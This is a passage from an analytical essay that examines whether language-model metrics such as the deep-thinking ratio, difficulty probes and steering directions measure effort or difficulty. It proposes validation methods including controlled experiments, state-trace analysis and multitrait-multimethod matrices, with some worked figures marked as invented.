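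Whether the name "deep-thinking" fits also depends on what the last layers do. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work by Csordás and colleagues, who found that the second half of a model's layers contributes much less than the first, and that skipping later layers has a smaller effect on predictions. They also found no evidence that models use the later layers to combine partial results in multi-step problems. If that is right, late settling may reflect a final adjustment of the wording more often than a difficult inference.

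Chen's paper cites this work to support the idea that predictions can stabilise before the last layer. A defender of DTR could add that late settling involves more than small adjustments to a token's probabilities. If the final layer puts nearly all its probability on one token, and that token settles late, its apparent probability must have stayed below 29% through most of the model. This reply is fair if the lens decodes the earlier layers correctly.

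Curth and colleagues set the demand of each task in advance, as an experiment on effort should. They wrote short stories about families that end with a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the model had to supply the relationship. A story with two links is easy, while one with ten requires the model to combine ten relationships. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to do all the computation in its layers, without writing out any steps.

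In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the lens showed the right answer emerging several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. The researchers describe the evidence from pretrained models as limited, and found clearer effects in models they trained further on the task.

This is better support for a relationship between depth and demand than any correlation with accuracy, because the number of links does not depend on whether the model gets the answer right. But it concerns one token in an artificial task, and the researchers did not calculate DTR. A similar effect could easily disappear when averaged over the thousands of tokens in a reasoning trace, which include routine ones such as "and" and equals signs.

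Their results also show that late changes don't always improve the prediction. In almost all the models, the last layers moved some probability away from family words and spread the predictions out again, perhaps to make the model less overconfident. The most extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning on ten-link stories. Through the lens, its accuracy reached up to 50% in the middle layers but fell to 10% at the last layer, where its top prediction was often a blank to fill in. The researchers think the unusual prompt format may be partly to blame. DTR would count many such changes as deep thinking, even though the model's earlier answer was better.

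### Choosing answers with DTR

DTR can be useful even if it doesn't measure what its name suggests. Chen and colleagues apply it to a common way of improving accuracy, which is to have a model answer the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Their method, Think@n, starts 48 responses, calculates DTR from the first 50 tokens of each, and finishes only the half with the highest ratios. It then takes the most frequent answer among the finished responses.

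They tried this on four benchmarks with GPT-OSS-120B and a small Qwen model. In all eight comparisons, Think@n was at least as accurate as a vote among all 48 responses, and it used about half as many tokens. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, for example, Think@n reached 94.7% accuracy with about 155,000 tokens per problem, compared with 92.7% and about 308,000 tokens for the vote.

Any rule that drops half of the responses after 50 tokens will roughly halve the compute, so the saving doesn't show that DTR chooses a good half. The most informative baseline would be a vote among 24 responses picked at random, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The gains are also small, since two percentage points on AIME 2025 is less than one of its 30 problems. The full vote scored 92.7% in the main comparison but 90.0% in a second experiment with the same model and benchmark, a larger difference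 than the gain from Think@n.

That second experiment varied how much of each response the researchers used to calculate DTR.

| Tokens used | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 94.7% |
| 100 | 92.0% |
| 500 | 92.7% |
| 1,000 | 92.7% |
| 2,000 | 92.0% |
| Whole response | 94.0% |

The researchers chose 50 tokens because it did best on this benchmark, so the benchmark cannot also independently test that choice. Still, the result is useful for saving tokens, though it is hard to reconcile with the claim that DTR measures effort. In both geometry answers, the first 50 tokens mostly restate the problem and start to place the circles. DTR cannot be detecting the work of finding the solution at that point, because that work comes thousands of tokens later. It may instead be detecting the style in which the response begins, such as how soon the model writes down numbers and coordinates.

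Ren's team also tested how informative self-certainty is early in a response. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, the score from the end of a response ranked a right answer above a wrong answer to the same problem 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. The score from the first 4,096 tokens did so only 55% of the time, and in about the first 2,000 tokens it barely differed between right and wrong answers. Chen's comparison of Think@n with selection by self-certainty used the first 50 tokens for both, so it probably tested self-certainty at its weakest. But if self-certainty is nearly random after 50 tokens, selecting by it can roughly stand in for the missing random baseline. Think@n did better in seven of the eight comparisons, which suggests that DTR carries some information that early.

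Settling depth would need only a weak relationship to correctness to improve a vote. Ren and colleagues show that voting amplifies weak signals when a right and a wrong answer are almost equally popular. Suppose 40% of responses give the right answer, 36% agree on the same wrong one, and the rest are spread across other answers. By their approximation, a vote among 48 responses picks the right answer about 62% of the time, and a vote among a random 24 about 59%. If selection shifts the shares among the chosen 24 only slightly, to 42% and 34%, the vote is right about 67% of the time. A score that is barely better than chance at judging a single response can therefore make a vote among the selected half more accurate than a vote among all the responses.

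People can use Think@n to get answers with less compute without deciding what DTR measures. They would only have to check that it still beats using a random half of the samples on their own model and questions. There is less support for using DTR to tell whether a model is working hard, since DTR went down in the one reported result in which the researchers told a model to reason more.

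## Reading difficulty from a model's hidden states

Researchers compute settling depth with a fixed formula, but they have to train a difficulty probe. Several teams have trained probes that predict a question's difficulty quite well from a model's hidden states, before the model writes any tokens. Researchers use "difficulty" for several different quantities, and *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) predicts the model's expected performance. A model may not use everything that a probe can read, so accurate predictions are not enough to show that the model itself "knows" the difficulty, as the paper's title claims it does.

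### How a linear probe works

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, used the simplest kind, a linear probe. It takes the hidden state h of the last token in the prompt and computes

predicted difficulty = w · h + b

Here w contains one weight for each number in the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant, b. Suppose a hidden state had three numbers instead of several thousand, the weights were (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and b was 0.1. A question with the hidden state (2, −1, 0.5) would score 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. One with (0.5, 1, −0.5) would score 0.15, so the probe would rate it easier.

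Training finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to a set of difficulty labels, usually by minimising the average squared error. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels even if they are random, so researchers often penalise large weights, and test the probe on new questions. Most studies report Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the questions in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. When the labels only record success or failure, researchers use AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen failure as harder than a randomly chosen success, which would be .50 if the ratings were random.

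The weights w also define a direction in the space of hidden states. Adding a positive multiple of w to a hidden state raises the predicted difficulty, so researchers can shift the hidden states along this direction and see whether the model behaves differently.

### Three quantities called difficulty

The labels can come from three places:

- Human difficulty comes from people's ratings or error rates.
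- A model's own difficulty is its failure rate over many attempts.
- Structural complexity is a feature of the task, such as the number of steps that each depend on the one before.

These can disagree completely, as some invented figures show.

| Question | People who fail | Model's failure rate | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the author of an obscure sonnet | 95% | 5% | 1 |
| Say which cup hides a coin after 30 swaps | 25% | 2% | 30 |
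| Answer a famous riddle, reworded to remove the catch | 10% | 60% | 2 |

The sonnet is the hardest question for people, the riddle is the hardest for the model, and the cups question takes the most steps. Even the number of steps depends on the solver, as element interactivity does, because someone who knows a shortcut needs fewer.

Real labels disagree less, but still a lot. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics. The share of models that failed a problem correlated with its human difficulty label at only .35 in one set and .54 in the other. With eight models, that share can take only nine values, which lowers the correlation somewhat. But *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) estimated difficulty from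 repeated attempts by 32 models and found similar correlations. The estimates correlated at .42 with the difficulty levels in a mathematics benchmark, .55 with the ratings of programming problems, and .56 with the number of clauses in logic puzzles, a structural measure.

A group's failure rate can also differ from that of one model. Three quarters of the models in Bao's study failed a problem about complex numbers that a small Qwen model solved. When the researchers presented the same problem in seven other ways, the Qwen model got only two right, so its first success had made the problem look easier for that model than it was.

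Failure rates can also reflect faults in the test. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), which looks for plain-language explanations of why questions are hard, found that wrong reference answers affect few questions but have a very large effect on measured difficulty. A model may easily solve a question with a wrong reference answer and still be marked wrong every time. Most of the explanations, however, concerned what the solver has to do, such as multistep bookkeeping in which one result feeds the next calculation, rather than surface features such as question length.

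### Human difficulty and the model's own failures

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models. With difficulty labels based on human results, the best probes reached a correlation of .88 on competition mathematics and .81 on programming problems. With labels based on how often other language models failed, the best correlation on school-level word problems was only .58. They concluded that models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for models, but the questions changed along with the labels. School-level problems probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems, which would lower the correlation.

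A follow-up fixed this. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict human difficulty and the model's own success rate on the same competition problems. They compared the probes with two baselines that did not use the model at all, one based on the words in the question and one on its length. These are some of the correlations:

| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
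|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: probe | .87 | .84 | .83 |
| Human difficulty: words | .72 | .74 | .74 |
| Human difficulty: length | .15 | .15 | .15 |
| Own success: probe | .64 | .58 | .40 |
| Own success: words | .47 | .42 | .25 |
| Own success: length | .27 | .30 | .19 |

Human difficulty was still much easier to decode. Noisy labels are unlikely to explain this for the Qwen model, because its success rates came from 50 attempts at each question. GPT-OSS-20B made only five attempts at each, and at high effort it solved 84% of the problems by majority vote. Many problems must have had the same label of five successes out of five, so the probe had few differences to rank. That may account for part of the fall from .58 to .40. The researchers think more reasoning also makes the model's success harder to read from its hidden states before it starts.

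They also argue that trace length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failing. Their results don't separate the two, because traces were longer both on problems that people found hard and on problems where the model succeeded less often.

The success probes partly carried over to other mathematics benchmarks. A Qwen2.5-Math-7B probe trained on the MATH benchmark had an AUROC of .85 on new MATH questions and .72 on school-level ones. A GPT-OSS-20B probe trained on school-level questions scored .21 on AIME problems at high effort, which is worse than guessing. But that test had 30 problems and the model solved nearly all of them, so the figure depends on very few failures. The study did not test whether a mathematics probe works on code.

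Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each MATH question to one of five models or effort settings. This gave 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, including the cost of reading the question, compared with 92.0% for $40.00 when GPT-OSS-20B answered everything at high effort. Using medium effort throughout saved slightly more without a probe, giving 91.4% for $11.78. The probes may still be worth using for the extra 0.7 points of accuracy, regardless of what they measure.

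### Decoding and use

A hidden state contains information about many features of a text, such as its topic, length and style. A probe can use any feature that correlates with difficulty, even one that doesn't affect how the model answers. For example, in a collection that mixes contests for younger and older students, a probe could predict human difficulty from each contest's style.

Baselines show how well such cues predict difficulty on their own. In the follow-up study, the words in a question predicted human difficulty at .72 to .74, not far below the probes. Length alone predicted almost nothing, so a researcher who checked only length would have underestimated what surface cues can predict. In the study by Gjølbye and colleagues, five surface features of the prompt, such as its length and how many numbers it contained, explained 4% of the variation in difficulty for programming problems.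 The best probes on the reasoning models in that study explained 22% to 37%. A baseline for source would predict difficulty using only the name of the contest or website that each question came from.

Lee and colleagues trained probes on mathematics problems, using labels they describe as human ratings. They then adjusted jointly for topic, prompt length, and the model's uncertainty about its first token. The correlation fell from .85 to .10 for a Qwen model, from .87 to .43 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and from .82 to .29 for a Llama model. They emphasise that all three correlations stayed positive, but the Qwen model's was very small.

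This adjustment may remove too much, because some topics really are harder than others and a model may be uncertain because a problem is hard. The probes also picked up something besides topic. Without retraining, they ranked problems in the separate MATH500 benchmark with correlations of .47, .25 and .41, and the correlations within its seven subjects averaged about the same. These correlations were much lower than on the original data.

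Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe itself does the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes that read grammatical properties of words. The researcher gives each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be in class 7, and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict these labels. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

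selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 75% on random ones has a selectivity of only 15 points, so much of its accuracy may come from memorising. Selectivity is an imperfect measure because the hidden states may still be useful for the control task, even though its labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method scored 74% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

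This control has to be adapted before it can be used for difficulty. The same words recur in new sentences, but every test question is new, so no probe could predict a separate random label for each question, and every probe would look selective. A researcher could instead give every question on a topic the same random label, to measure how easily the probe can recognise topics. They could also shuffle the real labels within each topic, since a probe that only recognises topics would do just as well on the shuffled labels.

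*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for position rather than topic. Its probes predict which hidden states from a reasoning trace will lead to the right answer when researchers insert them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. When the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, average AUROC fell by .28 for one model and .26 for another, so the original probes must have used more than position.

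### Difficulty or a forecast of failure?

A probe trained to predict a model's own failures can learn to use any cue that predicts them. Suppose a model fails most geometry questions because the diagrams are missing. A probe could score well by detecting geometry, and would then rate a one-step geometry question as difficult even if the model always gets it right. Such a probe might be good enough for choosing which model should answer a question, but it would not show that the hidden state contains an estimate of difficulty.

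*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tests other researchers' finding that hidden states from the first few tokens of a trace predict whether an attempt will succeed. Bulut closely reconstructed one of their probes using public answers to 128 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of .849. When Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the AUROC fell to .496, which is about chance. The high overall score was misleading because the probe detected which problems the model tended to fail and could not predict which attempts at a given problem would fail.

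The overall score hides this because it combines two comparisons:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. If λ is .10, a probe that guesses within problems (.50) and scores .90 between them gets .10 × .50 + .90 × .90 = .86 overall. Many studies use one attempt per problem, so λ is 0 and the result says nothing about the course of an attempt.

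Bulut also found that a predictor can match published probes without reading the question or the trace. On 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of other attempts at the same problem predicted an answer's success with an AUROC of .873. Published AUROCs for probes range from .79 to .95.

This undermines the claim that early hidden states reveal how an attempt is going. It is more favorable to difficulty probes, which are supposed to detect differences between problems. But problems also differ in topic, source and whether a diagram is missing, and Bulut's comparison does not separate these from difficulty. To separate them, researchers need pairs of problems that differ in difficulty but not in the suspected cue.

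### Pushing a model along the difficulty direction

The best reply to these doubts is to test both transfer and intervention. If a direction found on mathematics problems also predicts difficulty on science questions and code, it isn't just detecting mathematical topics. Pushing the hidden states along that direction can then show whether it affects the model's behavior or only predicts difficulty.

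Some early interventions provide little support. Lugoloobi and Russell pushed a small Qwen model towards "easy" and found that it solved more mathematics problems and wrote shorter answers. In their example, the unaltered model repeated one word until it ran out of space, and the push stopped the repetition. They did not compare this push with pushes in random directions, which might also have stopped it.

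Lee and colleagues altered attention heads, the parts of a layer that collect information from earlier tokens. They strengthened the heads that seemed to respond to hard problems and weakened those that responded to easy ones. The probe's difficulty score rose, but they had used the same probe to choose the heads. With a separate probe, the score rose clearly in only one of three models, and in that model altering other heads of similar strength raised it more. Compared with altering those other heads, the change also made a Llama model write more and the DeepSeek-trained model write less. Making a problem seem harder could have either effect, since a model might try harder or give up, so a test that counts both as success is not a strong one.

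The most impressive results come from Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They subtracted the average hidden state for the easiest MATH questions from the averages for harder ones, then added multiples of the resulting direction at every layer and token, with positive multiples pushing towards "hard". The table gives some of their results on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

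| Model | Result | Push of −0.2 | No push | Push of +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning tokens | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 |
| | Accuracy | 5.7% | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning tokens | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 |
| | Accuracy | 15.4% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning tokens | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 |
| | Accuracy | 48.4% | 60.6% | 55.9% |

Although the direction came from mathematics, it also changed the length of the models' traces in science, with similar effects in code. In most models, pushing towards "hard" lengthened the trace and pushing towards "easy" shortened it. This is evidence that something along the direction affects behaviour.

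The direction may reflect the length of the reasoning rather than the difficulty of the question. These models write more on harder questions, so the difference between hidden states on hard and easy questions also contains whatever makes a trace long. Sheng and colleagues found that the push acts partly by changing how likely the model is to produce the token that ends its reasoning. A direction that mainly controlled when to stop would also transfer from mathematics to science. They argue that stopping does not fully explain the effect, since simply rescaling that token's score gave unstable results and the push also affected words such as "Alright".

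Gjølbye and colleagues tested one of the same models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and found no such effect. When they pushed its hidden states along a difficulty probe's direction on programming problems, its traces stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens, as they did with random directions. The hidden states followed a straighter path during reasoning on harder problems, after correction for length, but the push had no consistent effect on that path. Removing the decodable difficulty information from recorded hidden states left the path's relation to difficulty unchanged. This test is weaker, because removing a handful of directions out of 3,584 would hardly change the path's shape.

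Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Gjølbye and colleagues altered one layer instead of all of them. More importantly, they removed the influence of trace length from the data before training their probe. If the direction Sheng's team found works because it carries information about length, a direction without that information should not change trace length, and Gjølbye's did not. Applying both directions at the same layers, on the same questions, would test this explanation.

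*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly reports that a probe could detect errors that spread through a model's reasoning, but that pushing the model's hidden states along the probe's direction changed the error rate no more than a random push did.

A push can also change behaviour by putting the model into a state that it would never reach on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore tests whether a successful push recreates a hidden state that the model naturally uses. The strongest pushes towards "easy" in Sheng's study probably did not recreate such a state. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 5.7% on four-option questions, where guessing gives about 25%. This suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which should not happen on questions it finds easy.

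## How to test whether a model metric measures what it names

Before running any tests, researchers who want to call a number a model's effort, demand or deliberation can guard against many of the faults described so far. Some researchers chose a metric's settings by looking at accuracy, some changed two things at once, and some decided what a result meant after seeing it.

### Six requirements

| Requirement | Evidence that would meet it |
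|---|---|
| The definition does not mention success | Researchers can compute the score without knowing whether the answer is right, and did not use accuracy to choose its settings |
| Researchers can change the named quantity by itself | An experiment changes, for example, the number of dependent steps and keeps the length and layout of the prompt the same |
| Researchers predict the direction in advance | A dated document states which scores should rise, fall or stay the same |
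| A second method agrees | A score from a different kind of data ranks the same problems in a similar order |
| The score is separate from rival quantities | It responds more to its own quantity than to the others, according to a direct test of the difference |
| The score adds something to cheap predictors | Predictions for new problems improve when researchers add it to length, entropy and token type |

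A metric can depend on accuracy even when its formula doesn't include it. Computing the deep-thinking ratio (DTR) doesn't require the right answer, but Chen and colleagues chose its thresholds partly by how well the resulting ratio predicted accuracy. They could instead have chosen the thresholds that made DTR best track the number of steps in a set of artificial problems. Difficulty, when defined as a model's failure rate, depends on accuracy by definition, so it can't explain why the model fails.

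In *Recent Approaches for Assessing Cognitive Load From a Validity Perspective*, Krell, Xu and colleagues distinguish what a researcher measures, how they measure it, and why the observation justifies a conclusion about the construct. A metric's formula specifies only how the measurement is made.

Some advance predictions will be that a score does not change. A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was small, so the researcher should state beforehand how large a change would matter, say 0.10 standard deviations. If the estimated change is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.02, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, and a change that matters is unlikely. With a standard error of 0.10, the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.23, and a change that matters is still possible.

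A second method should share as little as possible with the first. Two versions of DTR with different distance formulas would agree partly because both use the same hidden states. Asking the model how hard it tried is a very different method, but its answers may be unreliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared what models reported about their own traits with human ratings of 2,500 of their responses and found a gap between the two.

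Researchers can check whether a demand metric adds anything by predicting the number of steps in new problems, first from length, entropy and token type, and then with the metric included. If the share of variation explained rises from 60% to 61%, the metric is nearly redundant. A redundant metric can still be valid. Token count is already a good measure of the computation performed, so a metric that adds nothing to it might be a good measure too.

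### An experiment with eight conditions

Here is a problem for which researchers can set the demand themselves:

> Start with 7. If the number is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add 5. What is the number after 3 steps?

The answer is 44, reached through 26 and 13. If the question instead asks for the number after 12 steps, the answer is 152, and each step needs the result of the one before. Both problems use both parts of the rule. The two prompts differ in only one number, so prompt length can't explain a difference in the scores.

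Each prompt also contains the same 20 irrelevant sentences, such as "Maria's number is 31, and she adds 4 whenever it is odd." In one layout they form a separate paragraph before the problem, and in the other they are mixed in with the problem's sentences. Both layouts contain the same words, so only the work of finding the relevant sentences differs.

Finally, the model answers at either its low or high effort setting. Two step counts, two layouts and two effort settings make eight conditions. With 200 starting numbers and 20 runs of each prompt, the experiment takes 32,000 short runs. Every starting number appears in all eight conditions, so the researchers can compare the conditions on the same problems. They should leave out starting numbers whose sequence repeats within 12 steps, because a model could use the repetition as a shortcut.

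The table gives the predictions. "Demand" here means what the problem itself requires, apart from its layout.

| Measure of | 12 steps instead of 3 | Irrelevant text mixed in | High effort setting | Result that would refute the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Rises | No change | No change | It rises with the effort setting, although the problem is the same |
| Presentation cost | No change | Rises | No change | It rises as much with extra steps as with mixed-in text |
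| Effort | Rises, if the model adapts to the problem | May rise | Rises, if the model does more computation | It stays level or falls when the model does more computation on the same problem |

The predictions for effort are the loosest, because a model may or may not put more computation into a harder problem. Changing the effort setting is the decisive test, but only if the setting changes how much computation the model does. Hu and Wang found that it hardly changed how much two OpenAI models wrote on arithmetic problems, so the team should check that the model does more computation at the high setting. If it doesn't, they should control the length directly by cutting traces short or extending them. Token count will pass this test almost automatically. DTR might not, since it fell at higher reasoning levels in one of the models Chen and colleagues tested.

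Suppose that a difficulty probe gives these average scores (all the results for this experiment are invented):

| | Separate text, low setting | Separate text, high setting | Mixed text, low setting | Mixed text, high setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| 12 steps | 60 | 62 | 66 | 68 |

The average score rises by 41 points, from 23 with 3 steps to 64 with 12. On average, mixing in the irrelevant text raises it by 5 points, and the high setting raises it by 2. If the team decided in advance to ignore changes of up to 6 points, and the margins of error are small, the probe passes as a measure of demand for this kind of problem. However, the probe could be responding to the number 12 in the prompt. Testing a different problem with dependent steps, such as the family stories that Curth and colleagues used, would show whether the result is more general.

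### Comparing conditions with equal accuracy

The probe could also be predicting failure, since the model will probably make more mistakes in 12 steps than in 3. To rule this out, the researchers need conditions that differ in demand but have the same accuracy, which they can look for by adding problems with other numbers of steps. Suppose the model solves 80% of the 12-step problems with separate text and 80% of the 6-step problems with mixed text. A score that only predicts failure should be the same for both. A measure of demand should be higher for the 12-step problems, and a measure of the load added by presentation should be higher for the mixed text.

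For effort, the easiest comparison uses problems that the model nearly always solves. If it gets 99% of the 3-step problems right at both settings but does twice as much computation at the high one, a measure of effort should rise, while a score that only predicts success will stay level.

Keeping only the runs with right answers can mislead, though it is simpler than matching accuracy across conditions. If the model solves half of the 12-step problems and nearly all of the 3-step problems, the successful 12-step runs may be the ones in which it happened to check its work. This would compare unusually careful 12-step runs with ordinary 3-step runs. The researchers should also confirm the match in accuracy on new runs, because two conditions can have equal accuracy by luck.

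### When one quantity looks like two

Now suppose the team records two other metrics, A and B, at the low effort setting.

| Condition | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, separate text | 20 | 10 |
| 3 steps, mixed text | 60 | 12 |
| 12 steps, separate text | 64 | 40 |
| 12 steps, mixed text | 66 | 45 |

On average, the extra steps raise B by 31.5 points, and mixing the text raises it by only 3.5. The same changes raise A by 25 and 21 points. These averages suggest, but don't establish, that B measures demand and that A measures something else, which includes the difficulty added by the presentation.

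But a single quantity, total load, could produce all of these numbers if it increased from each row of the table to the next. A would rise steeply with load at first and then level off, while B would barely move until load was fairly high. Both metrics would then measure total load, but A would be most sensitive at low loads and B at high ones. An ordinary statistical test for an interaction would probably find, correctly, that the manipulations affect A and B differently, but this wouldn't show that the metrics measure different things.

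State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, is designed for this problem. As Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014) explain in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, the researcher plots one measure against the other, with a point for each condition. If both measures depend on a single quantity, and neither falls when that quantity rises, the points must lie on a single curve that never slopes downward. The invented results fit such a curve because A and B put the four conditions in the same order.

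The values of A and B would not fit a single quantity if A had been 70 instead of 60 in the condition with 3 steps and mixed text. Going from there to 12 steps with separate text would then lower A from 70 to 64 and raise B from 12 to 40. A change in one quantity cannot make A fall and B rise unless one of the metrics sometimes moves in the wrong direction.

This is a stricter standard than the usual one. Dunn and colleagues argue that a dissociation is not evidence if it relies on a manipulation having no effect on one of the measures, because a tiny change in that measure in one direction would be consistent with both measures reflecting a single quantity, while a tiny change in the other direction might not. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (2019) applied state-trace analysis to databases of studies on reasoning and category learning that psychologists had cited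 as evidence for distinct processes, and many of the dissociations disappeared.

A single curve doesn't prove that there is only one quantity, because two quantities might have risen and fallen together in every condition. Trying more manipulations helps rule this out, which is one reason to include the effort setting.

Points that don't lie on one rising curve are not conclusive either. Output entropy, for example, could be low on easy problems, higher on moderately hard ones, and low again on very hard ones if the model becomes confidently wrong. Entropy plotted against a measure that rises steadily with difficulty would then rise and fall, even if both depended only on difficulty. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, argue that the method doesn't have to assume that measures only rise, and that this assumption limits its use. But without it, researchers need many more than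 four points to tell a curve from a scatter.

Even clear evidence for two quantities would not show that a model has two separate mechanisms. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, tested this on simulated neural networks, whose design they knew completely. They trained small networks to predict two kinds of sequence and changed only the learning rate, which controls how much a network adjusts after each error. They expected the plotted results to form a single curve. Networks with a single trainable layer produced one curve, but recurrent networks, which feed their earlier activity back in as input, produced two. They concluded that different processes within what most people would call one system can produce a two-curve plot.

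### Several quantities and several methods

An older check uses correlations instead of experimental effects. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. They argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method. For example, if a teacher rates a pupil's honesty and courtesy, the two ratings may agree because the teacher likes the pupil.

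For a language model, the traits could be demand, presentation cost and effort. One method might use three probes that read hidden states. The other might use the written trace:

- The number of separate steps in the trace stands for demand.
- The number of tokens saved when the irrelevant text is removed from the prompt stands for presentation cost.
- The total number of tokens stands for effort.

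A habit of wordiness could raise all three trace measures, just as a teacher's liking for a pupil could raise several ratings. Here are invented correlations across 500 problems. Each number in brackets is a measure's reliability, and each number in bold is the correlation between two methods of measuring the same quantity.

| Example that passes | Probe: demand | Probe: cost | Probe: effort | Trace: demand | Trace: cost | Trace: effort |
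|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: demand | (.90) | | | | | |
| Probe: cost | .20 | (.85) | | | | |
| Probe: effort | .45 | .25 | (.88) | | | |
| Trace: demand | **.70** | .10 | .35 | (.92) | | |
| Trace: cost | .12 | **.60** | .18 | .22 | (.80) | |
| Trace: effort | .38 | .20 | **.68** | .50 | .28 | (.95) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions, and this table meets them all:

- The correlations in bold are well above zero, so the two methods agree.
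- Each is higher than the correlations, in its row and column, between different quantities measured by different methods. For demand, .70 is higher than .10, .35, .12 and .38.
- Each is also higher than the correlations between different quantities measured by the same method. The highest of those is .50, between the trace measures of demand and effort.
- The quantities are related in the same way throughout. Demand and effort always have the highest correlation, and demand and presentation cost the lowest.

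The next example fails.

| Example that fails | Probe: demand | Probe: cost | Probe: effort | Trace: demand | Trace: cost | Trace: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: demand | (.90) | | | | | |
| Probe: cost | .75 | (.85) | | | | |
| Probe: effort | .80 | .72 | (.88) | | | |
| Trace: demand | **.40** | .38 | .42 | (.92) | | |
| Trace: cost | .35 | **.33** | .36 | .70 | (.80) | |
| Trace: effort | .45 | .41 | **.44** | .85 | .74 | (.95) |

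The demand probe correlates more with the trace measure of effort (.45) than with the trace measure of demand (.40), and the three probes correlate with each other at .72 to .80. The probes may all be detecting one feature of the prompt, and the trace measures may mostly reflect wordiness. A paper that reported only the correlations in bold would leave out these problems and could say that all three probes had significant support from a second method.

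In real data, two traits measured by the same method often correlate more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, children rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at .74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske thought that most measures of individual differences would fail the comparison with shared-method correlations, and most of the variables fail it even in their own made-up example. A metric that meets only the other conditions may therefore still be useful, though part of its score comes from the method.

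In their meta-analysis of cognitive load questionnaires, Krieglstein and colleagues could not apply the full test to the correlations between loads, because students' ratings were the only method of measurement. A correlation between two loads could have come from the loads themselves or from some students' habit of giving high ratings.

The original conditions also don't account for measurement error or include statistical tests. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fixes both problems by estimating what the correlations would be without measurement error and testing each condition statistically. In the example that passes, a simple correction for unreliability raises the correlation for presentation cost from .60 to .60 / √(.85 × .80), or about .73.

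### Tests that only models allow

Because the experiment's two prompts differ in one number, researchers can run both and copy part of a hidden state from the 12-step prompt into the 3-step one. If they copy only the part that a demand probe reads, and the model then continues past the third step, that part affects how much work the model does. But it may represent the number 12 rather than demand. Copying it into a problem that doesn't state the number of steps would help distinguish the two.

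An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and its output is "on" if either of them is. Switching off just one changes nothing, because the other is enough. A researcher who tested each separately might wrongly conclude that the network used neither. Large models often have this kind of redundancy, and nobody knows in advance which combinations of components to test.

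The title of that paper refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found "active" regions in its brain because it involved many comparisons and didn't correct for their number. The equivalent test for a language model is to apply the metric to an untrained network with random weights. If the metric gives a similar result, it isn't detecting anything the model learned to do.

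The paper turns this into a statistical test. Researchers compute the metric's result, such as a probe's accuracy, for the trained network and for B random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

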